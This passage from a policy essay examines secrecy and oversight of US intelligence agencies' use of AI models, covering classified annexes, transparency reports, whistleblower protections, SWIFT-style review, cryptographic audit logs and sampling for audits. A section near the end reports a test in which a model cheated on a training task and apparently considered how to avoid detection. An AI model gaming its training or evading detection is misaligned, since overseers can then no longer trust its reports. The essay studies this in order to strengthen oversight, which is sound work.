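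The same court rejected that defence when the CIA used it to withhold records on drone strikes, because the agency had itself acknowledged having documents. EPIC's *Federal Appeals Court Rejects "Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Defense for Government Secrecy* (2013) contrasts this with the Google case, where press reports of a partnership did not count as an acknowledgement. By the same reasoning, no amount of reporting about Mythos would oblige the NSA to confirm a contract with Anthropic, but a public statement from the NSA's director might.

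Non-disclosure terms bind those who agree to them, and they can cover unclassified information. In 2012 the sheriff's office in Erie County, New York, signed an agreement with the FBI about devices that imitate mobile phone masts to locate phones. The sheriff promised that, if the FBI asked, he would seek to have a criminal case dismissed rather than reveal information about the equipment. A similar term in an AI contract could keep a defendant from learning that a model had picked him out. Individuals also sign away some of their freedom to speak. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book because he had not submitted it for review, although the government did not claim that the book contained classified information. AI developers' engineers accept similar duties when they get access to the most sensitive intelligence.

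A gag order can bind a company that never agreed to secrecy. The FBI can use a national security letter to demand customer records from a communications company without a judge's approval. It can also forbid the company to mention the letter if a senior official certifies that disclosure could cause certain harms, though the company can ask a judge to review the ban. Under a Section 702 directive, the government can demand the content of foreigners' messages, probably including conversations with a chatbot. Yahoo fought directives under an earlier version of that law in 2007 and 2008, while the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. Yahoo lost, and the public did not learn that it was the company involved until 2013. An AI developer could be fighting a similar case in secret today. But these powers concern users' data, and none of them clearly lets the government demand a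 model for an agency's own use.

The state secrets privilege can end a lawsuit by keeping evidence out of court. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in 1953, in a case brought by the widows of three civilians killed when a military aircraft crashed while testing secret equipment. The Court let the Air Force withhold its accident report without reading it. When the report became public decades later, it contained little about the equipment and much about poor maintenance. If a woman sued an agency because its model had wrongly labelled her a spy, the government could argue that naming the model or explaining its instructions would reveal a method. The judge might then have to dismiss her claim, even if the model had made an obvious mistake. In a criminal case, the government has to choose between revealing the evidence and risking the prosecution, as it had to in 1973 when a trial threatened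 to expose the NSA's watch lists.

### NSPM-11's classified annex

The clearest example of secret rules for AI is the annex to the June memorandum. Section 3(d), a single sentence, promises a classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, "to address sensitive national security issues". The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* noted in June that the annex's contents were not public. No official statement or press report appears to confirm either that the president issued it or that he missed the deadline.

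Unlike the 2026 text, the previous memorandum named one subject of its classified annex, which was how to counter adversaries' use of AI (White House, 2024). That told Americans that at least part of the annex dealt with foreign threats, and it is hard to see how it helped any adversary.

The missing information matters because the annex may change how agencies interpret the public text. Under Section 3(e) of the White House text, which includes the annex, agencies are to update their policies once the guidance promised in that section has appeared. The annex can't override a statute, but it could define "unauthorized" surveillance narrowly or explain when an agency may run a model on Americans' messages. It might equally contain only plans for chips and lists of foreign threats.

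Even Congress may struggle to see such a document. In 2018 President Trump signed NSPM-13, a classified memorandum on military hacking. The White House let the armed services committees read it only in 2020, after Congress had demanded such memorandums in the annual defence act. The administration could avoid a similar dispute by giving the intelligence committees the annex's full text and publishing its subjects, its date and whether it changes any rule about Americans. Some of the work NSPM-11 requires is already meant for publication. Officials must submit their methods for testing AI, and a joint strategy for managing its risks, for review "prior to publication", though they may keep some of the testing methods classified.

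### What agencies and companies already publish

The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 requires the Director of National Intelligence to review, with the Attorney General, each FISA Court opinion that contains a significant interpretation of law, and to publish as much of it as practicable. If national security requires the whole opinion to stay secret, the Attorney General must publish a summary of the interpretation instead. The public can then learn how the court interpreted the law without learning whose messages were at issue. The act set no deadline for publication until Congress added one in 2024, and officials missed it in September 2026 for the court's ruling on search filters. The act also covers only court opinions, so if an agency's lawyers decide in a memo what counts as "testing" a model, it does not require anyone to publish the memo.

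Yearly statistics give a broader view. Those published by the Director of National Intelligence include the number of Section 702 targets and the number of searches for information about Americans. They have helped Congress see changes, such as the sharp fall in FBI searches after 2023. But they include only what officials choose to measure. In 2017 the director told senators that it was not feasible to estimate how many Americans' messages the programme collected, although critics wanted this number most.

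The law also requires a yearly public count of the software flaws that agencies disclose through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The first report listed 39 disclosures in fiscal year 2023, ten of them made after officials reconsidered an earlier decision. It named no flaw that an agency was still using, but it also omitted the number of flaws kept secret, so readers could not work out what share had been disclosed.

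Companies may publish the number of secret demands they receive, but only in bands. The bands are between 100 and 1,000 wide, depending on how much detail the company chooses to give, and the lowest starts at zero. A company that reports 0–249 may have received 249 demands or none. Twitter sued for the right to publish exact figures but lost in a federal appeals court in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

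These reports would reveal little about access to AI models. They count demands for users' data, so an agency's purchase of a model would not appear in them. Under the more detailed options, a company that receives its first surveillance order for a new product must also wait 540 days before including that order. By then, the model its customers were using may have been replaced several times.

Finally, agencies publish rules with the sensitive parts blacked out. In 2016, after a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union, the government released most of the rules President Obama had set for drone strikes outside war zones. The Department of Defense publishes its directive on autonomous weapons without a lawsuit, and NSPM-11 orders an update and yearly reviews. Horowitz, one of the former officials who assessed NSPM-11, thinks making the directive easier for the public to understand could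 help (Nguyen and Horowitz). If the department can explain in public when a weapon may choose its own target, an agency can probably explain when it may use a model to search for an American.

### An illustrative yearly report on model access

Officials could combine these methods in one report. The example below uses invented figures for a single agency, and no government has adopted it.

| Entry | Invented figure | What it would show |
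|---|---|---|
| Developers supplying models | 1–5 | Whether the agency depends on very few companies |
| Staff who used a model in a typical month | 10,000–15,000 | How far use has spread |
| Models received for testing and later used in operations | 0–4 | Whether testing leads to operational access |
| Requests intended to find information about a particular American | 2,500–2,999 | How often the agency uses models to look at Americans |
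| Software flaws found with models | 300–399 disclosed, 50–99 kept | Whether the agency mostly repairs or exploits |
| Exceptions under NSPM-11 | 2 granted, 1 renewed | Whether temporary permissions are becoming permanent |
| Serious errors reported to overseers | 20–29 | Whether problems are increasing |
| Rules changed during the year | Text, without classified details | What the agency may now do that it could not do before |

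None of these entries identifies a target, a network or a model. The intelligence committees would receive the exact figures and the corresponding names. Agencies would probably resist publishing the number of flaws they keep secret, because a large figure would encourage foreign governments to search their networks. That number could go only to Congress if the public received the rest.

Such a report would be useful only if it defined its units. One request to a model can set off many searches, so an agency that counted only requests could report a modest figure while searching more than ever. The report would also need to use the same definitions every year and explain any change. Small numbers could reveal a developer's identity. If the count of developers rose from three to four just after a company advertised for engineers with security clearances, a foreign intelligence service could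 guess that the company was the fourth. Publishing wide ranges instead of exact counts, after a year's delay, would make this harder.

### Would disclosure help adversaries?

Intelligence officials often object that harmless facts become dangerous when combined. A staff total, a budget and a job advertisement may each reveal nothing, but together they may show that an agency has begun a new kind of operation. The objection is sound, but it is hard for outsiders to judge because they don't know what else an adversary already knows.

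But officials have overestimated this danger before. For most of the Cold War and many years afterwards, the government refused to publish even the total it spent on intelligence. A 2007 law requires a yearly figure for the main intelligence programme, which was $78.1 billion for fiscal year 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. The Department of Defense separately disclosed $31 billion for military intelligence and said that releasing the figure put no classified activity at risk. An enemy couldn't learn where the money goes from a yearly total for AI models any more than from these totals.

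The main reply to the objection is that secret rules are harder to correct. Correction is still possible, since the FISA Court reportedly ordered agencies to rebuild their search filters in a secret ruling. But that depended on a single court noticing the problem, while public rules also let rival lawyers, engineers and the people affected look for faults. Secret rules also cause practical problems for companies. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions that creates major uncertainty because officials never spell out the rules.

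The case for secrecy is therefore stronger for operational details than for rules. An adversary can exploit a target list or a prompt directly, so even a small chance of a leak matters. An adversary gains much less from learning that an analyst needs a supervisor's approval before asking a model about an American. If a rule contains an exploitable detail, such as the exact score at which a model counts as dangerous, officials can remove that detail and publish the rest.

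### Whistleblowers inside agencies

When officials hide something that ought to be public, an employee may be the only person able to reveal it. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets agency employees and contractors report an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or breach of the law, to Congress. The employee first goes to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the agency's head has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the employee may approach the committees directly, but must first tell the agency's head and then follow instructions on how to protect secrets.

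The route can fail when the complaint concerns powerful people. In August 2019 an inspector general judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine to be credible and urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence did not forward it to the committees within seven days, because the Justice Department had advised that it was not an "urgent concern" under the law. The committees received it in late September, after the inspector general had told them it existed and the dispute had become public.

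Other laws forbid agencies from punishing employees who use these channels, and since 2018 these laws have also covered contractors' employees. But employees generally have to rely on inspectors general and agency heads to enforce this protection, and inspectors general have become easier to dismiss. The laws also don't protect anyone who gives classified information to a journalist. The Espionage Act has no public-interest defence, so an analyst charged under it can't use the fact that she exposed a crime as a legal defence.

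### The gap at AI companies

A developer's engineer who has a security clearance and works inside the NSA is in roughly the same position as other contractors. If she sees analysts using a model unlawfully, she can tell the agency's inspector general or an intelligence committee, and the NSA is not allowed to retaliate against her. She can't tell her own chief executive unless he is cleared to know, so the company could keep supplying a model for a use that its contract forbids.

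The laws that protect uncleared employees were written for other problems. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects staff who manage the most serious safety risks when they report a danger of catastrophe or a breach of that law to state or federal authorities. A catastrophe must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so unlawful surveillance would rarely qualify. A more general California law protects employees who report any suspected crime to a government agency. It may save an employee's job, but it does not authorise her to pass on classified information or shield her from federal prosecution.

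An engineer without a clearance who maintains a developer's billing system might notice that a government account has sent ten million requests in a week. A cleared colleague then accidentally reveals that the agency is profiling protesters. The engineer may not know whether the remark is classified. If she asks the company's ordinary lawyers, she may spread a secret to more people without clearances. The state attorney general's office may be unable to receive what she knows. Her safest course is probably to tell an agency's inspector general or a cleared member of an intelligence committee's staff that she has a concern, and let them arrange how to hear it. But the 1998 law may not cover her if her company supplies the agency through an intermediary such as Palantir and does not count as a contractor.

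People in similar positions have revealed important programmes before. Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, had no clearance when he worked out that equipment in a San Francisco building was copying internet traffic into a secret room for the NSA. In 2006, after he retired, he took documents to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that was suing AT&T. The government did not prosecute him, but the next person might not be spared. Congress could close much of this gap in protection by letting any employee of a company whose model an agency uses, cleared or not, report suspected misuse to an inspector general or an intelligence committee without risking her job or prosecution. No operational detail would have to reach the public, and the overseers could tell the developer whether the agency had broken the developer's terms.

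## How could access be authorised, recorded and audited?

An inspector general checking a claim that analysts are using a model to profile protesters needs a document stating what the agency had permission to do and a reliable record of what it did. No public rule requires a US agency to keep both for every use of a frontier model. But surveillance law and a programme that searches international bank payments already contain most of a workable procedure.

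### A procedure in eight steps

Suppose the NSA receives an unreleased model for 30 days to test how well it can attack networks. On day 12, one of the agency's hacking units asks to try the model on a foreign ministry. The table shows how a sound procedure would handle this. "Proposal" marks a step that no known public rule requires for AI models.

| Step | What it would mean here | Status |
|---|---|---|
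| Written purpose | The testers list the abilities they will measure and the practice networks they will use | Exists for searches of bank data and of Americans' messages |
| Approval that rises with risk | A team leader approves a practice network, but a real target needs a senior official and a lawyer | Exists for surveillance; proposal for models |
| Separate teams and accounts | Testers cannot reach real targets, and the hacking unit cannot log in to the test copy | Proposal |
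| Tamper-evident logs | Software records every request and action, and an outsider can detect later changes | Ordinary logs exist; proof against tampering is a proposal |
| Independent review | Someone outside both teams reads the logs and can stop the work | Exists for bank data |
| Fresh approval for each new purpose | The hacking unit has to apply separately | Exists for some British research data; proposal for models |
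| End date | The testers' accounts close on day 30 | Exists for warrants and for exceptions under NSPM-11 |
| Deletion or return | The agency deletes any copy and confirms this to the developer | Exists for old bank data; proposal for models |

The written purpose matters most, because the later steps depend on it. "Improving cybersecurity" is too broad, since it would cover both the test and the attack on the ministry. A useful statement specifies the task, the data, the people involved and the version of the model. If the statement covers only the current version, the agency can't gain new abilities through an update that nobody considered.

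Requiring approval for every small update would be tedious. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests a more practical trigger, using a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches people at all mental work. Technical staff would have to report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed one of a list of abilities. An agency could use a similar list to decide when it needs fresh approval.

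The level of approval should also depend on how much control the agency gains. Hurel and colleagues distinguish outside testers who can only query a model from those who can inspect its weights. A request for the weights should therefore go to a more senior official. For the riskiest uses, someone outside the agency could decide. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts whose approval would be legally binding, which would require an act of Congress. Such a board could consider a few dozen requests a year, but not every new task an analyst takes on.

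Separating testers from operators is hard because the people best able to test a model's hacking skills are often hackers. Staff could move between the teams if they left their accounts, exploits and results behind. A flaw the testers found would leave the test system only through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, so that other departments could object before the hacking unit used it.

### The SWIFT reviewers

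The closest precedent for the independent review comes from banking. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, runs the network banks use to send each other payment messages. Weeks after the 11 September 2001 attacks, US officials began a classified programme to search those messages for terrorists' transactions. The CIA ran the programme and the Treasury oversaw it, according to Finextra's *US government taps Swift data*. SWIFT handed over the data under administrative subpoenas, which do not need a judge's approval.

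The programme already had some outside supervision when newspapers exposed it in June 2006. A Treasury official said that SWIFT's auditors could stop any inquiry, according to the US State Department (2006). He added that another auditor, the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, had reported only one improper search, for which an employee was removed from the programme.

In 2010 SWIFT began processing some messages only in Europe, so the United States needed the European Union's agreement to continue. The resulting treaty strengthened supervision. SWIFT now has three full-time overseers at the Treasury, and the European Commission appoints another. An analyst must enter the target's link to terrorism before the software runs a search. The overseers can see the search and the reason for it, ask for more evidence, and block it. They check most searches as they happen and the rest within one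 working day, and the Treasury shares no results until they have finished.

Between December 2018 and November 2021, the overseers checked all 29,807 searches, questioned 697 and blocked 114 (about one in 260) as too broad, according to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022). It is unclear from these figures whether so few were blocked because the analysts were careful or because the overseers were lenient. But analysts have a reason to justify each search properly if they know that someone will read it.

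The programme has also become narrower in some respects. Each year the Treasury evaluates which data has been useful. After one evaluation, it recommended dropping three countries or territories and two types of message from its requests, but adding three others. An agency could review its models in the same way and end access that had produced little.

Deletion proved harder. The Treasury must delete data that no search has extracted within five years. In September 2020 it discovered that old data had survived in a copy that staff had made, with an auditor watching, while moving files to new storage. Analysts could not search the copy, and the Treasury deleted it within a week, again with auditors watching. A copy of a model's weights could survive in the same way, but unlike the Treasury's copy, it might be ready to run.

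### What critics found lacking

Early critics doubted that the auditors were independent. ACLU and Privacy International's *Booz Allen Not An Independent Check On SWIFT Surveillance* (2006) pointed out that Booz Allen was a prominent defence and intelligence contractor. A firm that depends on the government for much of its business has a reason not to embarrass it. Having SWIFT and the Commission appoint the overseers largely answers this objection. It does not answer the objection in emptywheel's blog post *SWIFT* that reviewers who share an office with the people they review tend to become cooperative.

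A more serious weakness concerns how much data the Treasury receives. The overseers check searches, while Europol, the EU's police agency, checks the requests for data. According to EUobserver, Europol's own supervisory body found in 2011 that the first four requests were "too general and too abstract" to evaluate, but Europol had approved them all. American officials had given Europol's staff more information orally, so the supervisory body could not tell whether it justified the approvals. Europol also does not know how much data SWIFT then transfers, according to Statewatch's *Transfer of personal financial data by Europol to the United States*.

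The written justifications later improved, and Europol did not need to ask for more information about any of the 33 requests it received in the latest period. But Europol has an interest in approving requests, because it receives almost half of the leads that the searches produce. Whoever reviews an agency's access to a model should not also receive the results.

The joint reviews by European and American officials have been fairly light. The second checked no logs (European Commission, 2012). In the sixth, the European team could see the logs of every search but examined only 20 in detail, and some of the information in those remained classified. The team found no violations, but if one search in 100 had broken the rules, a random sample of 20 would have had only about an 18% chance of including a violation.

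By the end of 2021, no European had used the treaty's procedure for asking whether the Treasury had respected their rights in handling payment data, so the reviewers had no outside complaints to compare with the logs.

### Proving that sealed records follow the rules

The public has to trust what the SWIFT reviewers report. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a way for outsiders to check a secret process for themselves without reading the secrets. The paper starts from US court orders that require technology companies to hand over customers' data. Judges often seal these orders for a limited time, but courts forget many of them, so they stay sealed permanently. Judge Stephen Smith had proposed publishing a cover sheet with basic facts about each order. Frankle and colleagues wanted to prove more than the cover sheets would, while revealing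 less about each case.

In their design, a judge who issues an order also posts a "commitment" to a public ledger, a list that anyone can read and nobody can alter. The commitment fixes the order's contents without revealing them. A standard version, the Pedersen commitment, turns the contents into a number *m*, adds a random number *r* and publishes

*c* = *g*ᵐ × *h*ʳ,

where *g* and *h* are public constants and only the remainder after division by a large prime number counts. Take *g* = 2, *h* = 3 and the prime 23. If *m* is 5 and *r* is 7, the product is 69,984 and the remainder is 18. Publishing 18 does not give away the 5, because *m* = 1 and *r* = 2 also produce 18. When the seal expires, the judge reveals *m* and *r*, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

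With such small numbers, the judge could cheat by revealing 1 and 2 instead. With numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to find a second pair without knowing which power of *g* equals *h*. The shortcut that the NSA is suspected of building into Dual_EC has the same form, so an agency should not choose the constants for a system meant to check it.

The law enforcement agency then posts a commitment to its request for data, together with a zero-knowledge argument, which lets anyone check that a statement is true without learning anything else. The agency could prove, for example, that the email address in its request is the one in the judge's order. In a simple version, the agency divides one commitment by the other. If both contain the same *m*, the powers of *g* cancel, leaving only a power of *h*, and the agency proves that it knows the exponent. Frankle and colleagues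 use a more general method, which can also show that a request matches one of last month's orders without identifying which. The company posts a similar proof about the data it hands over.

These proofs would make some abuses much harder. In 2016 police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor who had forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Her forged orders would have had no matching commitment from a judge, so she could not have produced a valid proof.

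The courts can also publish totals without revealing any judge's figures. Suppose one judge has issued 7 orders and another 4. The first splits her 7 into 20, −31 and 18, and sends one number to each of three servers. The second does the same with his 4, split into −5, 12 and −3. Each server adds the two numbers it received, giving 15, −19 and 15, and these sum to 11, the total number of orders. Neither judge's count can be worked out unless the three servers pool the numbers they received. The full design uses 12 servers, one for each regional appeals court, because a calculation that needed hundreds of judges online at once would stall whenever one dropped out.

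### From court orders to model logs

An agency could post a cryptographic commitment for each approval and each session with a model. It could then prove that every session fell under a current approval, used the approved version and came from an account on the right team. Several agencies could jointly compute how many requests concerned Americans without revealing their separate totals. A list of commitments can still reveal information, since a burst of entries on one night might suggest an operation. The agency could reduce this risk by posting entries in daily batches of a fixed size, or by showing the list only to cleared overseers.

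The proofs cannot show that the log is true. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that no technology can force people to record what really happened. Their design relies on the agency and the company seeing each other's actions, so that each risks exposure if it lies. If the two collude, they can post nothing or post a consistent set of false entries. The design then relies on a judge to notice when the evidence reaches court, but most intelligence never reaches court.

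The design therefore suits a hosted service much better than a model on the agency's own network. OpenAI could post an independent record of each session it hosts. When the agency runs the model alone, nobody else sees the session, so others have to trust the agency to log it honestly. A hardware device that recorded each use might help if someone outside the agency controlled it.

A valid proof also can't show that the stated purpose was sincere. If an analyst writes "counter-terrorism" beside a search for her former husband, the proof will still confirm that the search matches an approved category. It can't correct a bad rule either. The telephone records programme might have passed such a test, because the FISA Court had accepted the government's reading of "relevant". *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, an earlier paper by Goldwasser and Park, proposed using similar proofs to show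 that officials follow secret law. The public would learn that officials had obeyed the law, but couldn't judge whether the law itself was acceptable.

Later work has strengthened such proofs but still cannot ensure that the log is honest. In 2021 the cryptographers Matthew Green, Gabriel Kaptchuk and Gijs Van Laer designed systems in which an agency must activate a warrant, leaving a public trace, before it can decrypt messages. This would prevent some violations rather than only reveal them. In 2024 *zkLLM*, by Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang, described a way to prove that a particular language model had produced a particular answer without revealing the model's weights. An overseer could use such a proof to confirm which version an agency had run. But each proof took up to 15 minutes for a model far smaller than today's frontier models, so an agency could produce them only for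 selected sessions.

### How many sessions must an auditor read?

The SWIFT overseers could read every search because there were only about 40 per working day. If 10,000 analysts each sent a model 20 requests a day, their agency would generate 200,000 requests a day. The overseers averaged ten searches each a day, and at that rate checking every request would take 20,000 people. Even if reviewers worked ten times faster, the agency would need 2,000 of them, so auditors will have to read a sample.

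Suppose one session in 10,000 breaks a rule. The chance that a random check of 3,000 sessions finds at least one violation is

1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 26%.

The auditors would therefore find no violations almost three times out of four, even though an agency with a million sessions would have about 100. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would need to read about 30,000 sessions, and that number is almost the same whether the agency has a million sessions or a billion. At ten minutes per session, the reading would take three people about a year, which agencies that want $9 billion of computing capacity can afford.

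The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every violation. If they notice only half, they need to read about 60,000 sessions. Finding a single violation also reveals little about how common violations are.

Auditors can find many more violations by concentrating on sessions that look risky. Software could flag those that name Americans, retrieve unusually large amounts of data or fall outside an analyst's assignment. Suppose a million sessions include 100 violations, and the software flags 10,000 sessions that contain 60 of them. If auditors read a random 3,000 of the flagged sessions, they will find about 18 violations on average. If they instead read 3,000 sessions chosen at random from the full million, they will find less than one on average.

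The other 40 violations are among the 990,000 sessions that the software did not flag, so auditors who read only flagged sessions will never find them. These violations are likely to be of kinds nobody anticipated, or committed by people who know what triggers a flag. Auditors should therefore keep choosing some of the sample at random, and should change their criteria without telling the analysts.

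Neither method works well when each session looks innocent by itself. An analyst who profiles a protest group one member at a time may never trigger a flag, so auditors also need to compare an account's sessions over several months. The log also has to include what software does without an analyst's instruction. A sample of what analysts typed would not have exposed the NSA's automatic comparison of telephone records with its list of numbers, because no analyst had typed those searches.

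### The model's own conduct

An agency must also be confident that the model itself does only what it is authorised to do. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, note that most US rules against insider threats refer to "a person" and so may not cover a model with access to secrets. They recommend testing each model under the conditions of its actual job, monitoring it continuously, and deciding in advance what behaviour would end its access. Much of their evidence comes from artificial tests, and they accept that these may not predict how models behave in use.

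Software that the model cannot alter should produce the logs, because the model's own account of its actions may be unreliable. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) describes a test in which Mythos Preview cheated on a training task. Output from a tool that translates some of the model's internal activity into words suggested that it was considering how to avoid detection. Graves, who studies intelligence agencies, proposes rechecking models periodically, as agencies do with cleared staff, and recording which reports each model influenced, so that officials can reopen those reports if the model proves untrustworthy.

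Limited permissions offer more direct protection. A model approved to copy a foreign port's emails should have no means of controlling the port's cranes, however the model behaves.

### Emergencies

The main practical objection to such a procedure is delay. If an intruder is moving through a power company's network, the defenders can't wait for a board to meet. Most uses would not be delayed, because officials could approve categories of routine tasks, such as translation, in advance. Review can also be quick. Europol took an average of two days to check a request for SWIFT data.

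Surveillance law already lets governments act before a judge approves in an emergency. Under FISA, the Attorney General can approve surveillance immediately but must apply to the FISA Court within seven days. If the court refuses, the government generally cannot use what it collected, except to prevent death or serious injury. In Britain, a Judicial Commissioner must review an urgent warrant within three working days, and can reject it and order the agency to destroy the material it collected.

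An agency could apply the same rule to models. A senior official would approve the use by telephone, someone would write down the reason, and the system would log the use as usual. The approval would lapse after seven days unless an independent reviewer confirmed it. Until the reviewer decided, the agency would keep the results apart from its other files and use them only for the emergency. If the reviewer refused, the agency would delete the results. The agency could not undo an attack on a foreign network, so offensive uses should need approval from a more senior official, even in an emergency.

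Emergency powers can become routine if nobody checks their use promptly. Between 2003 and 2005, FBI agents obtained records from telephone companies with more than 700 letters that cited urgent circumstances and said subpoenas would follow. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general found that there had often been no emergency and that agents had often not requested the subpoenas. If an emergency account for an AI model closed automatically on the seventh day, ending access would not depend on anyone sending follow-up paperwork.
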